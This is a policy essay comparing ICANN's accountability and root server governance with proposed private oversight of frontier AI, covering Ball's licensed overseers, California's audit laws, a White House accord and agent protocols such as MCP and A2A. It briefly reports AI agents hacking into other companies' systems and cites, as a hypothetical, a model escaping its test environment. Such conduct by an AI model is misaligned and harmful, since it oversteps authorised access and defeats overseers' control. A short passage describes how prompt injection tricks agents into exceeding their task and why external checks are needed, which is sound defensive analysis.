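The dispute over .web is the best test of the new system because it was reviewed under the bylaws ICANN adopted for the transfer. Many people thought .web was the new domain most likely to compete with .com. In 2016 Nu Dotco won it at auction for $135 million, and it turned out that Verisign had supplied the money. The runner-up, Afilias, argued that this arrangement broke the auction's rules. In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide whether it did, and sent the question back to the board. The board later ruled against Afilias, which by then had become Altanovo. Bekele's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, published by CircleID, reports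 that Altanovo requested a second review and withdrew it in July 2026, and that ICANN had argued the panel could not order the steps that would have given Altanovo the domain.

A serious defence of ICANN is that an independent review determines whether it followed its own rules, so the natural remedy for an unfair process is to repeat it fairly. Courts often treat government agencies this way, sending a flawed decision back for the agency to make again. If a panel awarded domains itself, it would be choosing between applicants on the basis of a procedural dispute, possibly without a proper hearing for the others. On this view, DotConnectAfrica had won another chance to meet the criteria, and ICANN gave it that chance.

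Some applicants that win their reviews do eventually get their domain. ICM got .xxx. Amazon, the retailer, won its review over .amazon in 2017, and the domain entered the root zone in 2020 despite objections from Brazil and other countries in the Amazon region. Bekele includes the Amazon case in her list because it took years and ended only after political intervention. The case is also some of the best evidence against the prediction that governments would capture ICANN after the transfer, since several governments fought hard for the name and lost to a company.

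Bekele is still right about an important weakness, which is that a body reconsidering its own mistake has obvious reasons to reach the same result. By the time it decides again, the applicant may have spent years and millions of dollars, and someone else may already be using the domain. Binding rulings have not solved this, because a ruling can require ICANN to admit a violation without giving the claimant what it lost. Doubts also extend beyond disappointed applicants. A report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin describes participants asking whether ICANN's reviews led to real change or were just "procedural exercises".

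The old arrangement did little for losing applicants either, since NTIA checked procedure and never gave anyone a domain. But NTIA could frighten ICANN's managers in a way that three arbitrators cannot.

### The fight over root servers

In February 2026 ICANN received a plan for adding and removing root server operators, for which no procedure existed. A working group of operators and other ICANN participants had spent six years on it. The group approved its final report by consensus on 18 February, and its chairman, Brad Verd, then sent it to ICANN with a set of governing principles (Verd 2026). ICANN's chair thanked the group but did not promise to adopt the plan (Sinha 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group Final Report and Deliverables*).

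The group proposed a council with 24 votes. Each of the twelve operators would have one, the registries for generic domains would have six, and the registries for country domains would have six. The council could appoint, suspend or remove an operator.

Michael Palage, a lawyer who has worked on ICANN matters for more than 25 years, warned in early March that this could destroy ICANN. In CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, he objected that a committee under a California non-profit would gain the power to end the US military's role in "critical national infrastructure". He thought the Trump administration might respond with an executive order "seeking to reclaim the IANA function". His evidence was mostly about the administration's temperament, such as the 2016 claim by Stephen Miller, now a senior adviser to the president, that the transfer put internet freedom at risk. Palage also doubted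 that the administration would accept in wartime the principle that operators may not publish an altered root zone.

Replying in the comments, Milton Mueller called it "absurd" to describe a root server as American infrastructure, because the servers are supposed to work neutrally for everyone. He thought the American share was left over from history and saw no harm in considering cutting it by one or two, especially as the military's servers were known to be among the slowest. He worried more about the example Palage was setting. China, India and Russia also want root servers of their own, and if Washington treats its servers as national property, they have a better argument for doing the same. If there was no shared procedure, he expected governments to fight over the servers as they had in Dubai.

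Mueller had the better argument about the servers. The military could not gain much by altering the root zone on its own machines, because resolvers that check the file's signature would reject the changes, and other operators would still serve the correct version. Palage's prediction also depends on the council wanting to remove an American agency. Operators would hold half the votes, so if they voted together, the registries could not outvote them.

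An executive order would not easily restore the old system either. The government's role rested on contracts with ICANN and Verisign, and the ICANN contract has expired. Washington could pressure both because they are American companies, but the root server operators abroad would then have to decide whether to keep copying the file. John describes relations between ICANN and the operators as a "balance of terror", in which ICANN never does anything that would make the operators refuse, and they avoid provoking a confrontation. A government that took over the file would have to deal with the same operators, and with less goodwill.

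The Internet Architecture Board later criticised the plan from the opposite direction. According to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, a German report, the board told ICANN on 15 October 2026 that the council would be too weak to hold the operators to account, yet would offer them funding and practically guarantee their position. It wanted six changes before ICANN created the council:

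- seats for more groups, such as ordinary users, governments, engineers and the regional address registries;
- equal voting weight for the operators, the registries and everyone else;
- no double votes for organisations with two roles, such as Verisign;
- an independent body to hear appeals over the appointment, suspension or removal of operators;
- checks on the council like those the community has over ICANN's board;
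- a binding decision on funding.

ICANN's board was still considering the plan that autumn, and CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* listed important unresolved questions about how to carry it out. Palage feared that the council would be too independent of Washington, while the engineers worried that it would depend too much on the operators. If the board accepts the engineers' changes, the operators will lose the votes that currently make Palage's scenario unlikely.

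### The United Nations and the ITU

Supporters of the transfer had expected it to weaken the case for putting governments in charge, but the record since then is mixed. On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the Tunis summit. According to ICANN (2025), whose chief executive addressed the meeting, governments agreed that running the internet requires a multistakeholder approach. They also gave the Internet Governance Forum, which the summit had set up as a five-year trial, a permanent mandate. Writing for the Internet Society in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025) called the decision a significant victory.

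The Forum's permanent status secures its survival but does not increase its power, and its recommendations are still non-binding. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), a January commentary, argued that "permanence has not translated into authority", because governments now make the rules that matter through security laws, trade agreements and criminal law. ICANN is in a stronger position because governments cannot easily change the root zone without it, whereas they can pass security laws without asking the Forum.

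Several governments have also sought a separate track for themselves within the Forum since 2005, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor of internet policy, writes in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). Opponents fear that such a track would turn the Forum into an intergovernmental negotiating body. Experts who met in New York in April 2026 instead recommended a "Government Dialogue" within the existing format.

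The ITU remained the other possible home for internet names and addresses. Its member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 for the conference that sets its work every four years. Before the meeting, governments proposed giving the ITU a larger role in internet identifiers and the security of the domain name system. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African countries had proposed changing how the ITU reviews the telecommunications treaty that had divided the Dubai conference. The Internet Society opposed reopening negotiations on the treaty, as some proposals would have done. It had asked in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) whether governments would respect the UN's recent endorsement of the multistakeholder model or use the ITU to get around it.

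The public results do not settle this. Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the final documents. The ITU's announced priorities, listed in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), include submarine cables, AI standards, affordable access and radio spectrum for lunar missions, but not names or addresses. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that the ITU had not announced how delegates resolved the internet proposals and had restricted access to the provisional text. A modest resolution widening the ITU's work on identifiers would be much easier to miss than a decision to move the IANA functions, which would have been hard to keep quiet.

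NTIA opposes a larger role for the ITU. On 25 February 2026 the agency's head, Arielle Roth, said the United States "must remain vigilant against efforts to transform the ITU into a centralised 'internet regulator'", according to TelecomTV's *NTIA switches funding focus to AI-RAN*. She said some states had pushed for this at the UN review in December, and that many ITU members did not accept free expression as a principle. She also said Washington would support the re-election of the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to keep the ITU to technical work. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth Says U.S. Must Lead Global Network Standards to Protect Speech* (2026) reported that she warned in the same speech that European, British, Canadian and Australian rules for online platforms could spread foreign limits on speech to the United States.

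This is close to the American position in Dubai in 2012, but neither report of the speech includes the praise for ICANN that used to accompany it. In 2023 NTIA told an ICANN meeting that the stable growth of the internet was "the ICANN success story" and that the multistakeholder model was critical to it. Roth defended "decentralised private sector innovators and engineers", a phrase that describes ICANN's participants without endorsing the organisation. She did not threaten to take back the IANA functions. Palage's warning came about a week later, and he acknowledged that ICANN described its own work with NTIA as constructive.

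## Private oversight of frontier AI with US government backing

No AI company answers to anything like ICANN. But since 2024, an AI executive, a policy researcher, the state of California and the White House have each proposed or set up an arrangement similar in form, in which government-sponsored private bodies set or check the rules.

### Altman's proposal

Altman brought up ICANN in the last of four recommendations he made in the Washington Post in July 2024. The other three concerned security at AI companies, building data centres and power plants, and policy on exports and foreign investment. The fourth was about who would set global norms for AI, and he gave the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN as possible models. In the passage Axios quoted, he wrote that the US government had established ICANN "to standardize how we navigate the digital world".

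This combines two features of ICANN, which was a private body that made rules for a technical system and which one government could overrule. A new body could have either feature without the other. Altman's two models also work in opposite ways, since states run the atomic energy agency, which inspects nuclear sites, while governments only advise ICANN, which inspects nothing. Altman did not choose between them. According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), he wrote that "identifying the right decision-making body is important" but that the bottom line was America's lead. That left open whether governments would vote and whether the new body could stop a company from releasing a model.

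ICANN also fits badly with the rest of the op-ed. Altman wanted a US-led coalition to keep democratic countries ahead of authoritarian ones in AI. The root zone includes every country, and ICANN refused to remove Russia from it even during the invasion of Ukraine. A coalition against China could still set up a private standards body, but it could not claim ICANN's neutrality.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied on the day the op-ed appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he called the op-ed's safety component "vaporware" and complained that Altman wanted investments that would help his business now and an international organisation at some distant date. His criticism of the op-ed as vague is fair, but his charge of self-interest is only partly fair, because he agreed that the country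 needed better cybersecurity and clear export controls.

### Ball's licensed overseers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a much more detailed scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature would create a commission to license private overseers. Applicants would need technical and legal credibility and would have to show that they were independent of the industry. Each overseer would write its own standards for safety and security. Developers could choose whether to sign up with an overseer, which would audit them once a year and certify those that passed. The commission would audit the overseers and periodically decide whether to renew their licences.

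The overseers would examine whole companies rather than single models. Ball favors this because developers now change their models almost weekly, so it soon becomes unclear what a rule about "the model" covers.

In return for joining, a developer would get protection from some lawsuits under American tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone else's wrongdoing injures them or causes them to lose property. If a customer used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover breaches of statutes such as civil rights or consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from its test environment and starts committing crimes.

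Ball thinks developers would want this because some form of tort liability probably applies to them already and nobody knows how courts will use it. Judges and juries without expertise could end up writing the first safety standards, on whatever subject the first big case raised. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. Anyone Manus harmed would find it easiest to sue Anthropic, even if Anthropic had little to do with the harm.

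Ball argues by analogy that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and that the law protects other basic technologies, such as electricity, in much the same way. But nobody expects a telephone company to listen for fraud, whereas Ball's own list of sensible safeguards includes monitoring how customers use a model and detecting illicit requests. A company that can see misuse and stop it has more responsibility than one that only carries the call. Ball also acknowledges that the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas developers could decline the regulation he proposes.

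The scheme therefore depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts rarely hold them liable for what their customers do, the protection is worth little and few will join. Ball accepts this and presents it as a test of whether companies prefer his system to existing law. He would also consider weaker protection, which could stop above $500 million of damage or give certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to disprove. He expects that some companies would not join on those terms.

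### Why private, and why several

Ball has practical reasons for not giving the job to a government agency. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he thinks overseers will need AI to supervise AI. Congress also underfunds work that both parties support. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was still using outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. Developers also need to share safety information with each other, but competition law makes this risky without an intermediary, and they may not trust a regulator with their secrets.

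Ball also fears that a single regulator would become a "legal chokepoint", with teachers, lawyers, doctors and other professions that AI threatens lobbying it to slow the technology down. The many letters against .xxx support this concern, but the dispute also casts doubt on his remedy. He would limit the commission to judging whether an applicant was technically competent, without broad power to make rules. The Commerce Department claimed a similarly narrow, technical role over .xxx and still asked for a delay when the letter campaign continued.

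Ball's scheme has a sounder basis than ICANN had in one respect, because its overseers would get their authority from a statute. Froomkin found that ICANN lacked such authority. Developers could also refuse the overseers' terms, which owners of .com names could not do under ICANN.

Ball writes that private governance organisations "operate more readily across international lines than do governments", though he does not develop the point. He sees no path to a global AI regulator, partly because the United States and China are rivals and partly because he thinks countries have a right to decide how they use AI. He wants the United States to build a working system at home that other countries could copy when they were ready.

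ICANN's experience supports Ball's claim to some extent, since it has contracts with companies all over the world. But companies abroad accepted its terms because they could not get a domain into the root zone any other way. An American licence would protect a foreign developer only in American courts, which would help if it had American customers but not if someone sued it in Paris. Other countries would have to pass laws offering their own protection. If several did, one audit might satisfy all of them, which is probably the most realistic form of Ball's claim. He makes a similar argument about American states, which could each adopt the scheme while the same overseers worked in all of them.

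### The most lenient overseer

Ball raises the objection that developers would choose the most lenient overseer and a strict one might have no customers. His answer is that the commission can revoke an overseer's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer that the overseer had certified then loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. If companies A and B both choose a lax overseer and B's model causes a disaster, A could lose its protection too, so A has a reason to avoid that overseer.

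This would probably deter some developers. But a lax overseer saves A money every year, while the loss of protection is a distant possibility that depends on someone else's mistake. The threat also works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. There are very few frontier developers, and if most of them shared an overseer, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits in the middle of a crisis. The Commerce Department had the same problem in 2000, when it could not drop ICANN without creating uncertainty about the root zone.

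Ball's scheme avoids part of that problem because developers could move to another licensed overseer. He admits that revoking an overseer's licence is a blunt instrument and says he means it only for serious misconduct. Ordinary leniency would therefore be addressed only when licences come up for renewal, which may be too late. The commission's threat would be more credible if it could also impose fines or limit how many developers one overseer may certify.

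The overseers would also need experts, many of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the overseers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry. He credits the idea of competing private regulators largely to a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the overseers would supervise.

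### California's two laws

The California bill SB 813 originally resembled Ball's scheme closely. According to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the version that state senators considered in April 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that one of these organisations had certified. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

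Legislators then removed most of what made the bill resemble his plan. In one draft recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification created only a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care. By January 2026 they had removed the legal protection and given the attorney general's role to a new state commission. They later dropped the commission and gave the job to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department.

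Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have staff with enough technical expertise and can stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or dropping these organizations that take into account factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. To identify standards, it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

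Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make them liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called the framework voluntary and said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

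On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which does impose duties, but on auditors rather than developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell covered audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors pay an annual fee, may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

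The independence rules are looser than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. An auditor can now work for a frontier developer as soon as the audit is over.

Together, the two laws create a supply of approved auditors but very little demand for them. Ball's scheme relied on legal protection to attract developers, but California kept the certification and dropped the protection. A developer might still hire a designated auditor to reassure customers or insurers, or to have evidence to show a jury. But because audits are voluntary, developers with a lot to hide have the least reason to take part. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so legislators could later make outside audits of those frameworks compulsory.

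### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Newsom signed the two laws, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign. The meeting followed news that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems.

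The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
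- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Clinton administration planned the opposite for ICANN, which was to start under a government contract and later run independently.

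The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, sets up no government certification and does not identify the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no common testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who test for different things and both report no problems.

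Some of the accord's supporters see this freedom as its main strength. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that companies can pick a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and can change their methods as the technology changes. It also repeats a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises, which would give the accord some force. But the promises are so general that a company could keep them by hiring an undemanding auditor. The commission could more easily catch a company that hired no auditor.

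The objection about lenient overseers applies more strongly to the accord than to Ball's scheme, because under the accord no public body can disqualify a bad auditor. National Law Review notes that independent audits are common at banks and public companies. But the law requires those audits, and a regulator can discipline the auditors. The board committee is only as independent as the board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

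The regular meetings raise the competition law problem that Ball wanted private overseers to solve. Rivals that agree among themselves on when a model is safe enough to release may also be agreeing to limit competition, and a voluntary document cannot exempt them from the law.

The government's next steps are also unclear. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered agencies to propose within 60 days a federal definition of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. If Congress turned the accord into law, that definition could determine which companies the rules covered. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. Cato's main criticism was that companies still did not know when or on what grounds the government might step in.

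### Four points of comparison

The table compares the three AI arrangements with ICANN's position in its first two years. The closest AI equivalent of a change to the root zone is the release of a new or altered model. The table omits Altman's proposal because it is too vague to compare.

| | Who can refuse a change? | Who can replace the private body? | Who pays? | Do foreigners have a voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
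| ICANN, 1998–2000 | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Mainly companies that run registries or sell names | Some directors come from abroad, and other governments advise without a vote |
| Ball's scheme | Nobody, though an overseer can withhold its certificate | The commission, by revoking a licence, or the developer, by switching | Private funders, and probably developers through fees | US officials and political appointees run the commission |
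| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The state agency, or the developer, by hiring someone else | The developer, at market rates | The agency consults international standards bodies as it sees fit |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | The company | Presumably the company | No, since every signatory is American |

The biggest difference is in the effect of a refusal. If the Commerce Department had kept a domain out of the root zone, its registry would have had nothing to sell. A developer without a certificate can release its model anyway, and under Ball's scheme at worst it faces the same lawsuits as before. Approving changes one at a time would also be much harder for AI. NTIA's officials could quickly confirm that ICANN's staff had followed the procedure for a new server address. Nobody can check the safety of an altered model that quickly, and developers alter their models nearly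 every week.

Replacing ICANN was legally simple in 1998 but very difficult in practice, because it was the only body of its kind and Network Solutions would have gained from its removal. An AI auditor would be easy to replace, but the company it audits would usually decide whether to replace it.

This also changes the effect of industry funding. ICANN has always been funded by the industry it makes rules for, and companies in that industry helped choose its board, so its independence was limited. But those companies could not take their fees to a more lenient alternative. SB 813 bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings, which prevents the crudest form of corruption, but an auditor that reports serious problems can still lose next year's contract. Ball's scheme is better protected because the commission can revoke a licence, if it is willing to.

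Foreigners had little influence over ICANN in 1998, and their governments complained about it for the next eighteen years, but they had more influence than they have in any of the AI arrangements. NTIA had made it a principle that ICANN's management should reflect where the internet's users lived, and critics could hold Washington to that promise. The signatories of the accord made no such promise to anyone abroad, although they described their controls as a way to build a positive future for "the American people and the world". Alibaba, whose models were part of the agent in Ball's example, is not part of the accord, and Ball's scheme would cover it only if it wanted protection from American lawsuits.

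## Shared protocols for AI agents

Frontier AI companies have agreed on very little about how to build models safely, but they cooperate readily on how to connect their products. Much of this cooperation concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a flight or correcting a program instead of only answering questions. An agent that works within one company can follow that company's rules, but an agent that deals with another company needs a way to find that company's systems, prove whom it is acting for, use the tools on offer, and exchange messages in a format both sides understand. Companies handle this with protocols, published rules that let programs written by different people work together.

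### The main protocols

The best established protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A company that wants AI applications to use its calendar or database puts a small program called an MCP server in front of it. Any application that follows the protocol can then use what the server offers, so nobody has to write a separate connection for each pair of application and service. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025 and over 97 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits. Download counts overstate use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Adoption by Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI in ChatGPT, Google in Gemini and Microsoft in Copilot,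 is better evidence that the protocol is established.

Google wrote the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for agents that hand work to each other. A company publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what its agent can do and how to contact it. Another company's agent reads the card, agrees on a format and sends a task. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claimed that more than 150 organisations backed the protocol that August, and reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built it into their cloud services. Organisations that back A2A may not use it, but the cloud support makes it easy for most large companies to try.

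An agent can read a card only if it knows where to find it. Microsoft said that a person still had to find each tool, judge whether it was trustworthy and keep the connection working. On 17 June 2026 eleven companies, including Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published a draft specification to address this, called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. Companies list their agents and tools in catalogues, and registries make the catalogues searchable. When an AI application finds a suitable agent or tool, it connects directly, using whatever protocol that agent or tool already follows. ARD is much newer than the other two protocols, but GitHub and Hugging Face have already built search tools on it (InfoQ, 2026). One of the four people who wrote the draft works for GoDaddy, which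 sells domain names.

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists many rivals, including an Agent Communication Protocol from IBM, an Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and a discovery and identity project that began at Cisco. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that companies were in a "land grab". She thought the competition made sense because whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find.

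### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after the Linux operating system and much other shared software. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. By late October the foundation's *Projects* page listed ten projects, including MCP and A2A but not ARD.

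Large technology companies pay for the foundation and help direct it. The Stack reported that eight of them had each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". All eight are American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. European companies such as Ericsson and SAP joined at a lower tier, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The money does not directly buy control of the protocols. Anthropic said that MCP's maintainers, who decide on changes to the protocol, would keep running the project as before.

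Like ICANN, the foundation is a private body funded by industry. Unlike ICANN in its first eighteen years, it has no government contract, and it has less power over its users. A2A's documentation carries a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. If Google disliked a decision by the foundation, it could publish its own version and try to persuade others to adopt it. That would be difficult, since a protocol is useful mainly because others use it, but much easier than setting up a second root zone, because a program can support two protocols at once.

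### The American standards initiative

The US government began work on agents after the companies had written the leading protocols. On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Both NIST and NTIA belong to the Commerce Department. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without confidence in agents and a way for them to work together, the market could fragment and adoption could stall. It promised to support industry-led standards "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

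The initiative has three parts. First, NIST produces voluntary guidelines and represents American interests in international standards bodies. Second, it looks for obstacles to shared protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source protocols. Third, NIST researches agent security and how agents prove their identity.

Most of the output so far concerns identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published that February, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST received more than 600 responses and published a summary of them. In an August blog post, it argued that developers should start from the standards they already had, because many of the security problems with agents had troubled identity systems for decades.

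NIST's ten design principles for AI agents followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that agents often log in with credentials they share with a person or other programs, so nobody can tell afterwards what acted, for whom and with what authority. To address this, the principles would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access would be limited, temporary and easy to revoke, and a person would step in when the stakes were higher. The agent's permissions would be separate from its own decisions about what to try, and it could not alter the record of its actions.

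The last two principles matter because of prompt injection, in which someone tricks an agent into exceeding its task by hiding instructions in text it reads. A tricked model cannot be relied on to refuse, so something outside the model has to check each request. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

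This is useful work, but it gives Washington little control. MCP had spread across the industry before the initiative existed, and NIST has not tried to replace it. The Commerce Department could once keep a domain out of the root zone, but NIST does not penalize companies that ignore its guidelines. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's term for AI.

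### Standards as a control point

T.J. Pyzyk (2026) argued in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* that agent standards are the most likely place for a control point in AI. He leads AI policy at Capstone, a firm that advises investors, and previously worked at NTIA, where he supported US delegations to international standards bodies.

The internet had a centre in its names and numbers, and he thinks AI has no such centre yet. But agents will have to communicate across companies, log in on behalf of users and make transactions in a common language. He calls the protocols for this "the closest thing to a directory of names and numbers that AI might produce". He therefore argues that the government should spend more on AI research, strengthen NIST's AI centre and work with the leading companies on shared standards.

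He wrote in April 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military access to its models, and he wanted Washington to stop trying to force companies to comply. He argued that other countries were watching and would trust American standards less, as they had trusted ICANN less after the .xxx affair. He also expects the leader in AI standards to capture most of the economic value from AI, because business software, social media and cloud computing all grew on internet standards that the United States had led.

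The economic case is weaker than it looks, since anyone can use open standards. American companies did very well out of the internet, but they also had plenty of capital and a huge home market, so it is hard to say how much they owed to American leadership in standards. Pyzyk is more convincing when he says that influence is easiest to get early, because once thousands of companies have built on a protocol, changing it is expensive for all of them.

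A shared protocol gives a government less control than a directory that everyone must use. Anybody could write software that followed the DNS specification, so the specification gave the US government no hold over anyone. The government's power came from the root zone, the directory at the top of the naming system. If AI agents need only common protocols, Washington can influence the drafting but will have little power afterwards. A control point like the root would require a list of agents that everyone had to use.

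### Booking a trip

Such a list might be necessary even for a simple transaction. Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks her assistant, an agent made by one company, to book a flight to Oslo. The assistant finds a travel firm's agent, which looks for seats, takes payment and issues a ticket.

| Step | What the agents can rely on | Does it need one worldwide list? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a travel firm she has named | The firm's domain name, with an agent card on its website | Yes, and the root zone already provides it |
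| Find a travel firm she has never heard of | A search service or registry | No, several can compete |
| Check that the agent belongs to the firm | The domain name and a security certificate for it | No new one |
| Prove that the assistant acts for her | A login service that vouches for her, and a permission with limits | No, if the firm accepts several services |
| Exchange messages | A2A or a similar protocol | Only the short list of codes in the protocol |
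| Look up seats | The travel firm's own connections to airlines, perhaps through MCP | No |
| Agree on the airport | Three-letter airport codes | Yes, and the airlines' trade association already keeps it |
| Pay | A bank or card network | No, several exist |

Two of these steps clearly need a worldwide list, and in both cases somebody already keeps one. Both agents have to read OSL as Oslo, but human travel agents needed shared airport codes long before AI. The message codes are more like the protocol numbers that Postel used to keep. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains in a guide for developers that version 1.0 changed the code for a task in progress from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Older software could no longer read the messages. That was a nuisance for programmers, but they can write software that reads both versions without an international body to settle the matter.

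The first step relies on the DNS. A2A's designers recommend that a company keep its agent card at a standard address on its own website, so the travel firm's agent depends on the firm's domain name. If an American court ordered Verisign to redirect the firm's .com name, customers would lose access to both the agent and the website.

A CircleID commentary argued the opposite, that agents will make domain names superfluous because names exist for people to remember and machines that work directly with other machines do not need them. It predicted that the big AI companies would send traffic through their own private networks, with their own addressing systems, and that ICANN would become less and less relevant. But a name also stays the same when a service moves to another machine, which helps a program as much as a person, and the leading agent protocols use domain names partly for that reason.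 The commentary is more convincing about dealings within one network. If the assistant and the travel agent both ran on Google's cloud, they could find each other through Google's own directory, and Google would decide which agents to list.

A new control point could most plausibly appear where agents search for firms they don't already know. The people behind ARD have tried to avoid one. Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told InfoQ that the aim "isn't a single global catalog of every resource". The ARD working group expects different services to index different things and set their own policies on trust and ranking. This can work because two registries, like two search engines, can give different answers to "who sells flights to Oslo?" without breaking anything, whereas two answers to "where is example.org?" would break the link.

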